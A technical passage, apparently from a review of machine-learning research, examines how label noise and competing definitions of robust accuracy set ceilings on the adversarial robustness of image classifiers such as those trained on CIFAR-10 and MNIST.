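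Kienitz and colleagues also tested whether such blends harm a network. In one experiment, they added the 132 blends to small training sets. As the share of blends grew, accuracy on unperturbed test images fell, but accuracy under a simple one-step attack rose. In another, they added 26,608 blends, each less than half as far from its original image as that image's nearest neighbour of the other class. When the blends kept the original image's label, accuracy on test images with Gaussian noise rose from 52.1% to 60.0%, while accuracy on unperturbed test images fell. The networks were trained in the ordinary way on the extra images, so the results do not show that exceeding the threshold makes adversarial training less robust.

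### Memorised wrong labels

Ordinary labelling mistakes can make a network vulnerable even if no perturbation changes what an image shows. Suppose a neighbourhood holds 50 training points on average, and 5% of all training labels are wrong, at random. The neighbourhood then contains 2.5 wrong labels on average. The probability that it contains none is e^(−2.5), or about 8%, so it has about a 92% chance of containing at least one.

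A network that fits every training label outputs the wrong class at each mislabelled point. An attacker can move a test example to the nearest such point, which makes about 92% of test examples vulnerable. Ordinary accuracy may barely fall, because the network can confine each mistake to a tiny region that few test examples fall in. A classifier that ignored the wrong labels would avoid this problem.

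Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turn this argument into a theorem, which makes the following assumptions:

- A finite number n of balls with radius ρ together contain at least a share c₁ of all inputs.
- Each ball contains at least a share c₂/n of all inputs, where c₂ is at most c₁.
- All inputs in a ball have the same true label.
- Each training label is flipped independently with probability η.

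If there are at least (n/(ηc₂)) · ln(n/δ) training examples, then with probability 1 − δ every classifier that fits all the training labels has a robust error, measured against the true labels, of at least c₁ at radius 2ρ. That many examples are enough to put a mislabelled point in every ball, within 2ρ of every other point in the ball. For 100 balls that each hold 1% of the inputs, with 5% of labels flipped and 95% confidence, about 15,200 examples are enough to make every input vulnerable.

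Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, call the assumptions about the balls extremely strong and doubt that they hold even for MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their own theorem applies to any bounded region of inputs. Suppose the region contains a share μ of all inputs, N balls of radius ρ/2 can cover it, and the label noise rate is η. With roughly N/(μη) training examples, times a logarithmic factor, every classifier that fits the training labels has a robust error of at least μ/4 at radius ρ. The theorem still assumes that labels flip independently, that there are only two classes, and that the input fully determines the true class.

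Experiments confirm that memorising wrong labels can make a network much less robust. Sanyal and colleagues built a dataset from copies of one image of a 0 and one of a 1, added different Gaussian noise to each copy, and flipped some of the labels. With little Gaussian noise, the copies were too similar for the network to memorise the wrong labels, so it remained robust. With more Gaussian noise, it fitted every label, and its error under attack rose sharply even though its ordinary test error could stay close to zero. On the full MNIST dataset, wrong labels also raised the error under attack much faster than the ordinary error.

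In the artificial dataset, the network learned the correctly labelled examples first and the mislabelled ones later. Early stopping can therefore prevent some of the damage from mislabelled examples, as it does with robust overfitting.

Adversarial training reduces memorisation somewhat. Sanyal and colleagues gave 15% of the MNIST training images random labels. An ordinary network fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, of which 994 had random labels. But about 8,100 of the 60,000 training labels were wrong, since some random labels are correct by chance, so the adversarially trained network still fitted roughly seven in eight of the wrong labels. Adversarially trained networks also fail to fit some rare but correctly labelled images, such as those of an unusual kind of cat. This lowers ordinary accuracy, because the test set contains similar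 images.

### How far each memorised error spreads

The 92% example depends on having 50 training points in a neighbourhood. With ten points the probability falls to 39%, and with one to 5%. In CIFAR-10 most images are far from all others, so a neighbourhood of radius 8/255 around a test image almost never contains a training image. By this argument, wrong labels would then cause practically no vulnerability.

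The covering theorem has the same difficulty. For MNIST at ρ = 0.2, covering every possible image takes 5^784 balls, or about 10^548. (Paleka and Sanyal give a rougher estimate of 10^784.) Yet label noise already has a visible effect with the actual MNIST training set. The fact that real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because the theorem could explain how noise rate and radius trade off in the CIFAR-10 experiments only if the images lay on a surface with fewer than two dimensions.

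A better proof cannot remove the need for so many examples. Paleka and Sanyal prove that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy labels and still have a robust error close to zero if d is large. In 3,072 dimensions, 1.01^d is about 2 × 10^13. The training points are so far apart that the classifier can confine each wrong label to a tiny region around its training point, and few test examples can be perturbed into these regions.

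To explain the vulnerability of real networks, we therefore have to assume that their memorised errors extend beyond such small regions. Suppose each wrong label creates a region that an attacker can reach from a share s of all test images. With m training images and a noise rate of η, a test image is within reach of mηs such regions on average. If 5% of CIFAR-10's training labels were wrong, or 2,500, each would have to affect one test image in a thousand to give the same average of 2.5, and so the same 92%.

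Paleka and Sanyal use data on a line in a plane to illustrate how a few wrong labels can make a large share of examples vulnerable. One kind of classifier assigns the wrong class only to a tiny interval around each mislabelled point and remains robust. Another assigns the wrong class to a T-shaped region whose narrow stem touches the line at the mislabelled point and whose wide bar runs just above the line. Because all the data lie on the line, the bar does not affect ordinary accuracy, but a small upward perturbation moves any example below the bar into the wrong class.

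The paper gives some experimental evidence that neural networks behave like the second classifier. It also conjectures that for networks with one hidden layer, the number of examples needed to guarantee vulnerability grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the dimension.

The damage also depends on which images have wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 with three sets of labels: the original ones, human labels, about 9% of which were wrong, and labels with the same rate of random errors. All the networks fitted their training labels completely. The network trained on random errors was clearly more vulnerable, but the one trained on human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

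People mostly mislabelled atypical images, so the errors the network memorised there probably affected few test images. If a 9% human error rate does so little harm, the much rarer mistakes in CIFAR-10's original labels are unlikely to explain much of the low robust accuracy on that dataset.

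## Definitions of robustness and the ceilings they imply

Under the standard definition of robust accuracy, a classifier must output the original label even where a perturbation has changed the true one. Other definitions use different criteria for a correct output, so the best possible score on the same data can range from 0% to 100% depending on the definition.

### Six requirements on the same data

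Take the earlier example in which x is uniform between −1 and 1, the label is the sign of x, 5% of the labels are flipped at random, and ε = 0.1. A classifier might have to meet any of these requirements:

- **Original label:** output the example's own label at every input in the neighbourhood. This is the standard definition.
- **True label:** output the likeliest label of each perturbed input.
- **Unchanged output:** give the same output throughout the neighbourhood, right or wrong.
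- **Every possible label:** meet the standard definition and also match every label that could occur at any input in the neighbourhood.
- **Probabilistic:** label the original correctly and give the same output on at least 90% of the neighbourhood.
- **Adaptive radius:** label the original correctly and keep that output up to the point where the likeliest label changes.

The table gives the highest possible score and the scores of three classifiers. The second classifier outputs "positive" only above 0.05, so its boundary is slightly misplaced.

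| Requirement | Highest possible | Sign of x | Threshold at 0.05 | Always positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 95% | 95% | 92.75% | 50% |
| Original label | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 50% |
| True label | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 45% |
| Unchanged output | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Every possible label | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilistic | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 50% |
| Adaptive radius | 95% | 95% | about 48% | 50% |

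The pairing argument gave the 85.5% figure. The sign classifier's accuracy is 100% when measured against true labels, which is higher than its ordinary accuracy because flipped labels no longer count as errors.

The standard definition gives the sign classifier and the misplaced threshold the same score. The true-label definition separates them by 12.5 points, because every example between −0.1 and 0.15 can reach the strip that the misplaced threshold labels wrongly. If robustness requires only unchanged output, a classifier that ignores its input gets a perfect score, so this definition is useful only alongside a separate measure of accuracy.

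### The label that the output must match

Pydi and Jog note that there is no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the main definitions by what they compare with h(x′), the output at the perturbed input. Write c(x) for the true label of x. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, study two of the same definitions under other names:

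| h(x′) must equal | Diochnos and colleagues | Gourdeau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| c(x), the label of the original | Corrupted instance | Constant in the ball |
| c(x′), the label of the perturbed input | Error region | Exact in the ball |
| h(x), the output at the original | Prediction change | – |

Diochnos and colleagues trace the comparison with h(x) to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which made adversarial examples widely known. They credit Madry and colleagues (2018) with the framework behind the current comparison with c(x). All three definitions agree if the classifier labels every original input correctly and no permitted perturbation changes the true label.

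When a perturbation changes the true label, the standard definition can count a perfect classifier as wrong. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity functions, whose value depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even, so changing any one of those bits changes the correct label. If an attacker may change a single bit, a classifier that computes the function perfectly has a robust error of 100% under the standard definition and zero under the true-label definition.

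*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that once the neighbourhood covers the whole input space, a constant classifier does best under the standard definition of robustness, while the correct classifier still does best under the true-label definition.

The standard definition can also be too lenient. Diochnos and colleagues show this with rules that are true only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, and the true rule requires bits 1 and 2 to be 1. A learned rule wrongly requires another 18 bits to be 1 as well, so it outputs "false" almost always and is wrong on 25% of inputs. The average number of bits an attacker has to change depends on the goal:

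| Attacker's goal | Average number of changed bits |
|---|---|
| Change the output | 10 |
| Make the output differ from the original's true label | 7.75 |
| Make the output differ from the perturbed input's true label | 1 |

The learned rule looks robust in the first two rows because its output rarely changes. But an attacker can set the first two bits to 1, which makes the correct answer "true" while the rule still outputs "false". Some learning algorithms do produce rules with many unnecessary conditions, so Diochnos and colleagues recommend the true-label definition as the default.

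### Why a ceiling of 100% may be out of reach

Under the true-label definition, a classifier that always outputs the true label makes no robust errors. The ceiling on robust accuracy is therefore 100% whenever the input determines the label, but the training data may not contain enough information to learn such a classifier.

Gourdeau and colleagues prove this with a simple case. In every example, bits 1 and 2 are equal, and the label is a copy of one of them. A learner cannot tell which one from any amount of data, and doesn't need to for ordinary accuracy. But an attacker who changes one of the two bits creates an input where the two possible rules disagree. Any classifier is wrong on that input under one of the rules, so its robust error is at least 50% for at least one rule. Image datasets similarly lack labels for the perturbed images that never occur in them.

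Even a low ordinary error rate can lead to a high error rate under small perturbations. Diochnos and colleagues consider inputs made of n random bits and any classifier that is wrong on 1% of them. Changing about 1.17√n bits per input is enough to make the classifier wrong on half of all inputs. For n = 10,000, that is about 117 bits, or 1.2% of the input. This happens because, in high dimensions, a large share of inputs lies fairly close to any set that contains 1% of them. Zhang and Evans used the same reasoning for their limits on CIFAR-10, so those limits depend on an assumed rate of ordinary errors.

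### Counting only perturbations that keep the label

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, propose a less strict rule that uses a reference classifier g, such as human vision. They count a perturbation as adversarial only if the classifier being tested agrees with g on the original input, g gives the perturbed input the same label as the original, and the tested classifier does not. A mistake on the original counts as an ordinary error.

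Training can then minimise the ordinary error plus λ times the added adversarial error, where λ is a chosen weight. Suggala and colleagues prove that if g is a Bayes classifier, then for any λ, every classifier that minimises this sum is also a Bayes classifier, so robustness does not reduce ordinary accuracy.

For the uniform example without flipped labels, the errors are:

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Added error, label-preserving perturbations | Added error, all perturbations |
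|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Threshold at 0.1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Always negative | 50% | 0% | 0% |

With label-preserving perturbations only, the sign classifier is best for every λ. With all perturbations, it ties with the threshold at 0.1 when λ = 1, the standard definition. The misplaced threshold is better for λ between 1 and 9, and the constant classifier is best above 9. Part of this effect arises because the sum counts the two errors separately. When λ is large, a classifier can score better by misclassifying the original input, because an attacker can then add no further error.

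Suggala and colleagues show that the standard definition has no such conflict if the Bayes classifier's output never changes within ε of an input. They tested this on two separate squares of points with 30% label noise. A linear classifier kept the lowest possible ordinary error, 30%, for every ε up to the distance between the squares and the boundary. Beyond that distance, its error could rise. The experiment illustrates that noisy labels alone don't create the conflict, which also requires a boundary within ε of the data.

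Ordinary training is not sufficient for robustness, even under a definition that counts only label-preserving perturbations. Suggala and colleagues construct a classifier whose ordinary error is within two percentage points of the minimum, but whose adversarial error under this definition is at least 95%. The classifier gives tiny weights to a great many irrelevant coordinates, and an attacker can change all of them at once.

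### Requiring every possible label

In their first paper, Zhang and Sun argue that a robust classifier should be correct at the neighbours as well as consistent with the original. An input near a correctly classified cat isn't necessarily a cat, so an unchanged output there could be wrong. This is a good reason to use the true-label definition, but their formal condition is much stricter. It requires the output at each neighbour to match every label that has a positive probability there.

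No classifier can satisfy this at an input with two possible labels. The lowest possible error is therefore at least the probability that an input's label is uncertain, which is at least the Bayes error β (Theorem 3 of the paper). In the uniform example, every input has two possible labels, so the ceiling is 0%. Without label flips it would be 90%, but flipping one label in a million would reduce it to 0%.

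Corollary 1 derives a bound from β alone. With K classes, the largest posterior at an input is at least 1/K, so an uncertain input contributes at most 1 − 1/K to β for each unit of probability. The probability of uncertain inputs is therefore at least

K/(K − 1) · β

This is twice the Bayes error for two classes, but only 11% more than the Bayes error for ten.

Theorem 3 and Corollary 1 do not hold for the standard definition. Suppose there is only one possible input, with a posterior of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". A classifier that outputs "cat" everywhere has ordinary and robust errors of 10%, so β = R* = 10%. Theorem 3 would require an error of 100%, and Corollary 1 an error of at least 20%.

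Zhang and Sun acknowledge that certified accuracy, as researchers usually measure it, can exceed the ceiling from Theorem 3, so they introduced Equation 27, the formula behind the 67.49% for CIFAR-10. But their conclusion that the irreducible robust error is greater than β whenever β is positive depends on the strict condition. Under the standard definition, the irreducible robust error can equal β, as in the example with one input.

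To measure accuracy under the strict condition, they collected labelled points in each neighbourhood and checked whether the network classified all of them correctly. This score falls as more points are collected, even if the classifier and the distribution stay the same. In the uniform example, away from the boundary, the best classifier matches the labels of all m neighbours with probability 0.95^m, which is 49% for 14 neighbours and 1% for 90.

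Certified accuracy fell by very different amounts under the strict condition:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Original label | Every possible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.15 | 84.24% | below 10^−7 |
| Chan | 0.15 | 32.35% (as printed) | below 10^−7 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 73.78% | 41.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 60.12% | 54.26% |

The collapse on Moons is what the theory predicts, because the Gaussian noise gives both labels a positive probability everywhere. (The published procedure tests 10,000 points, so the smallest positive share it could find is 0.01%. The figure presumably means that no point passed.)

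The drop of almost six points on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain. Yang and colleagues found that images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, about 27 times the radius used here, so any recorded images within that radius of each other should share a label. If a network already outputs that label throughout the neighbourhood, checking these neighbours cannot reveal a new error. The drop probably comes from labelled points that are not recorded images, such as samples from the estimated densities.

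### Tolerating a share of failures

Probabilistic robustness allows the output to differ from the original output on a share κ of the neighbourhood. An example counts as correct if the classifier labels the original correctly and

P( h(x′) ≠ h(x) ) ≤ κ, for x′ drawn at random from the neighbourhood of x

This definition suits applications where perturbations are accidental. Zhang and Sun point out that aviation safety certification also accepts a small probability of failure. Their second paper studies the ceiling under this definition.

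They relate this ceiling to the standard one in three steps:

1. The best classifier outputs, at each input, the label that is most common among its own outputs in the neighbourhood.
2. The share of each label changes gradually from one input to the next, because nearby neighbourhoods overlap.
3. If a label has a share of at least 1 − κ around an input, it must still be the most common label at all sufficiently close inputs. The output is therefore constant in a smaller neighbourhood.

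For the ℓ∞ norm in n dimensions, they give the radius of this smaller neighbourhood as

ε (1 − (2κ)^(1/n))

The pair argument gives the same radius without assuming anything about the best classifier. Suppose two examples with different labels both count as correct, meaning that the output is wrong on at most a share κ of each example's neighbourhood. Wherever the neighbourhoods overlap, the output is wrong for at least one of the examples, so the overlap can be at most 2κ of a neighbourhood's volume. Two boxes of radius ε that are offset by s in every coordinate share (1 − s/2ε)^n of their volume. The examples must therefore be at least 2ε(1 − (2κ)^(1/n)) apart, and boxes whose radius is half that distance overlap at most at their edges.

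The ceiling for probabilistic robustness at radius ε is thus at most the standard ceiling at the smaller radius. With κ = 0.1, the number of dimensions makes an enormous difference:

| Dimensions n | (2κ)^(1/n) | Smaller radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 ε |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.553 ε |
| 3,072 | 0.99948 | 0.00052 ε |

In the uniform example, the smaller radius is 0.08, and the standard ceiling at that radius is 0.92 × 0.95 = 87.4%. The sign classifier reaches this ceiling, so the bound is exact. As κ rises from 0 to ½, the ceiling rises steadily from 85.5% to the ordinary ceiling of 95%.

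For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the smaller radius is about a thousandth of one brightness step. No two different stored images are that close, so under the theorem the score can be almost anything up to 1 − β. In many dimensions, a classifier can therefore be probabilistically robust with almost no guaranteed worst-case robustness.

The paper's numerical ceilings are less reliable than this argument because Zhang and Sun apply Equation 27 at the smaller radius. That formula can give an error above R*, so the ceilings can be too low. For CIFAR-10, they report a gap of 0.2% between the ceiling and the best network, which puts the ceiling at about 91%. The best ordinary model labels 99.5% of the test images correctly. For the ceiling to hold, random changes of at most two brightness steps would have to alter that model's output more than a tenth of the time on at least 8% of the images, which anyone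 with access to the model could test.

The accuracies themselves do not depend on Equation 27. Zhang and Sun tested networks from three training methods with and without the majority vote described earlier. At κ = 0.1 and the same radii as before, the best results with voting were 85.66% on Moons, 70.05% on Chan, 91.07% on FashionMNIST and 90.77% on CIFAR-10. These results exceed the certified accuracies in the first paper by only 1.4 points on Moons but by more than 30 points on CIFAR-10, where certification adds to the difference because it can miss robust examples.

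Voting raised accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 0.1 to 5.3 points, but it does not always do so, contrary to Zhang and Sun's claim. Suppose a classifier in two dimensions outputs A in a square that extends 0.95ε in each direction from an example labelled A, and B everywhere else. The output is A on 90.25% of the example's neighbourhood, so the example counts as correct at κ = 0.1. Voting cuts off the corners of the square, because most of a corner point's neighbourhood lies outside the square. The output is then A on only about 52% of the example's neighbourhood, so the example no longer counts as correct.

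The main weakness of the definition is that a classifier can satisfy it and still be vulnerable to an attacker, who needs only one successful perturbation. In the earlier example with 3,072 weak coordinates, the best ordinary classifier has a probabilistic robust accuracy of about 99.7% at a radius of 8/255 and κ = 0.1. An attacker limited to the same radius reduces its accuracy to about 85%, and no other classifier would be more accurate against that attacker.

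### Radii that depend on the input

A fixed radius can be too large near a boundary and needlessly small far from one. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) illustrates this with two points close to a boundary and a third far away. A radius small enough for the close pair gives the distant point less robustness than it could have. The paper lets the neighbourhood vary from point to point and looks for the most robust classifier among those with the highest ordinary accuracy.

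*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) defines a loss based on this idea. The loss uses the largest ball around each input on which a suitable Bayes classifier gives a constant output. The learned classifier is penalised unless it labels the input correctly and gives a constant output on that ball. The Bayes classifier's loss equals its ordinary error, so the ceiling is 1 − β, which is 95% in the uniform example.

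This avoids requiring a label where another is more likely, but it makes the score very sensitive to the exact position of the boundary. In the uniform example, the ball around a positive input x runs from 0 to 2x. With the threshold at 0.05, nearly all of these balls contain inputs that the classifier labels negative, so almost every positive example fails, including one at 0.9. The score falls from 95% to about 48%. A learned boundary is never exactly right, so a practical version would need some tolerance.

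It would also need an estimate of the radii, because the Bayes classifier is unknown. A simple choice is half the distance to the nearest training example with a different label, but this can go wrong in both directions:

- Flipped labels make the radii too small. With 1,000 training examples in the uniform example, about 50 have flipped labels, and the nearest of these is only about 0.02 away on average. Most radii would shrink to around 0.01, even far from the boundary.
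- Missing examples make the radii too large. The mean distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with another label is 0.479, and half of that is about 61 brightness steps. Perturbations of 25 steps can already change what people see, so radii of this size would bring back the wrong labels that adaptive radii are meant to avoid.

An attacker isn't limited to the smaller radii used near the boundary. An example 0.01 from the boundary gets a radius of only 0.01, but an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can still move it across. This matters if the application needs the label of the original input rather than that of the input it receives. Traffic sign recognition needs the original label, for example, because a sign with a sticker on it still has its original meaning.

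### Matching the true posterior

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, make a similar change for classifiers that output probabilities. Standard adversarial training compares the output at each perturbed input x′ with the posterior at the original x. Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares it with the posterior at x′:

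standard: E[ max_{x′} KL( p(y|x) ‖ h(y|x′) ) ]

SCORE: E[ max_{x′} KL( p(y|x′) ‖ h(y|x′) ) ]

Here h(y|x′) is the probability the classifier gives to label y at x′, and the KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. SCORE is zero when the classifier outputs the true posterior everywhere, so accuracy and robustness have the same optimum. A classifier that blurs the boundary can have a lower standard error.

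Compare two classifiers in the uniform example with flipped labels. One outputs the true posterior, which jumps from 5% to 95% at 0. The other does the same except within 0.1 of the boundary, where it gives each label 50%. Their standard errors depend on the measure of difference:

| Measure of difference | True posterior | 50% near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.265 | 0.099 |
| Squared Euclidean distance | 0.162 | 0.081 |
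| Total variation distance | 0.090 | 0.090 |

With KL divergence, the true posterior has almost three times the error of the blurred version. Pang and colleagues consider this a paradox because the true posterior should be the best possible answer. They think this mismatch is an essential reason for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

Minimising SCORE directly requires knowing how the true posterior changes with the input. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this from data, but the estimates were too noisy. They therefore replace the KL divergence with a distance D that satisfies the triangle inequality, which gives

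| standard − C | ≤ SCORE ≤ standard + C

where C is the average over x of the largest distance between the true posteriors at x and at any x′ in its neighbourhood. C does not depend on the classifier. Lowering the standard error therefore lowers an upper bound on SCORE. Once the standard error is below C, however, lowering it further raises the lower bound, and the classifier becomes smoother than the true posterior. Pang and colleagues suggest that this may help to explain robust overfitting, though they don't consider the explanation conclusive.

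The bounds are loose. In the example, C is 0.09 with total variation distance, and both classifiers have a standard error of exactly 0.09. SCORE is zero for the true posterior and 0.09 for the blurred version, so standard error cannot be used to distinguish a perfect classifier from an imperfect one.

Plain distances also worked poorly in training, so Pang and colleagues used the squared distance. In the example it still favours the blurred classifier, though less strongly than KL divergence does. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the squared distance improved existing training methods under AutoAttack, and networks trained with a million generated images ranked among the best on RobustBench at the time. RobustBench compares outputs with the original labels, so these results are evidence for a better training loss but don't show whether the networks match the true posterior at perturbed images.

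### Who supplies the true label

The standard definition has a large practical advantage because it needs only the recorded label. The true-label definition, adaptive radii and SCORE all depend on labels or posteriors away from the recorded data. Measuring a classifier's error under the true-label definition requires true labels for inputs outside the training set, which Gourdeau and colleagues call an obvious disadvantage. A formula provides these labels in constructed examples, but a person or a model has to label each perturbed photograph.

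People could judge the images on which an attack succeeds, roughly as the human study of attacked CIFAR-10 images did. That study left out the images that no longer fit their labels, which comes close to the rule of Suggala and colleagues, under which perturbations that change the true label are ignored.

An ordinary attack is not enough to measure error under the true-label definition, which also counts an error when a perturbation makes people see a new object but the network keeps the old label. The attack does not look for such images because the standard definition counts the old label as correct. Such images can be common, as the MNIST digits altered by hand showed. Finding them would require searching for perturbations that change human judgement and having people check the results. The CIFAR-10H votes that Zhang and Evans use do not provide these checks, since they cover only unperturbed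 images.

Suggala and colleagues also suggest using a well-trained network as a substitute for the reference classifier. This would require far fewer resources, but the substitute may share the weaknesses of the network under test. If a perturbation fools both, the substitute's label changes too, so under the rule, the attack counts as a legitimate change of label rather than an error.
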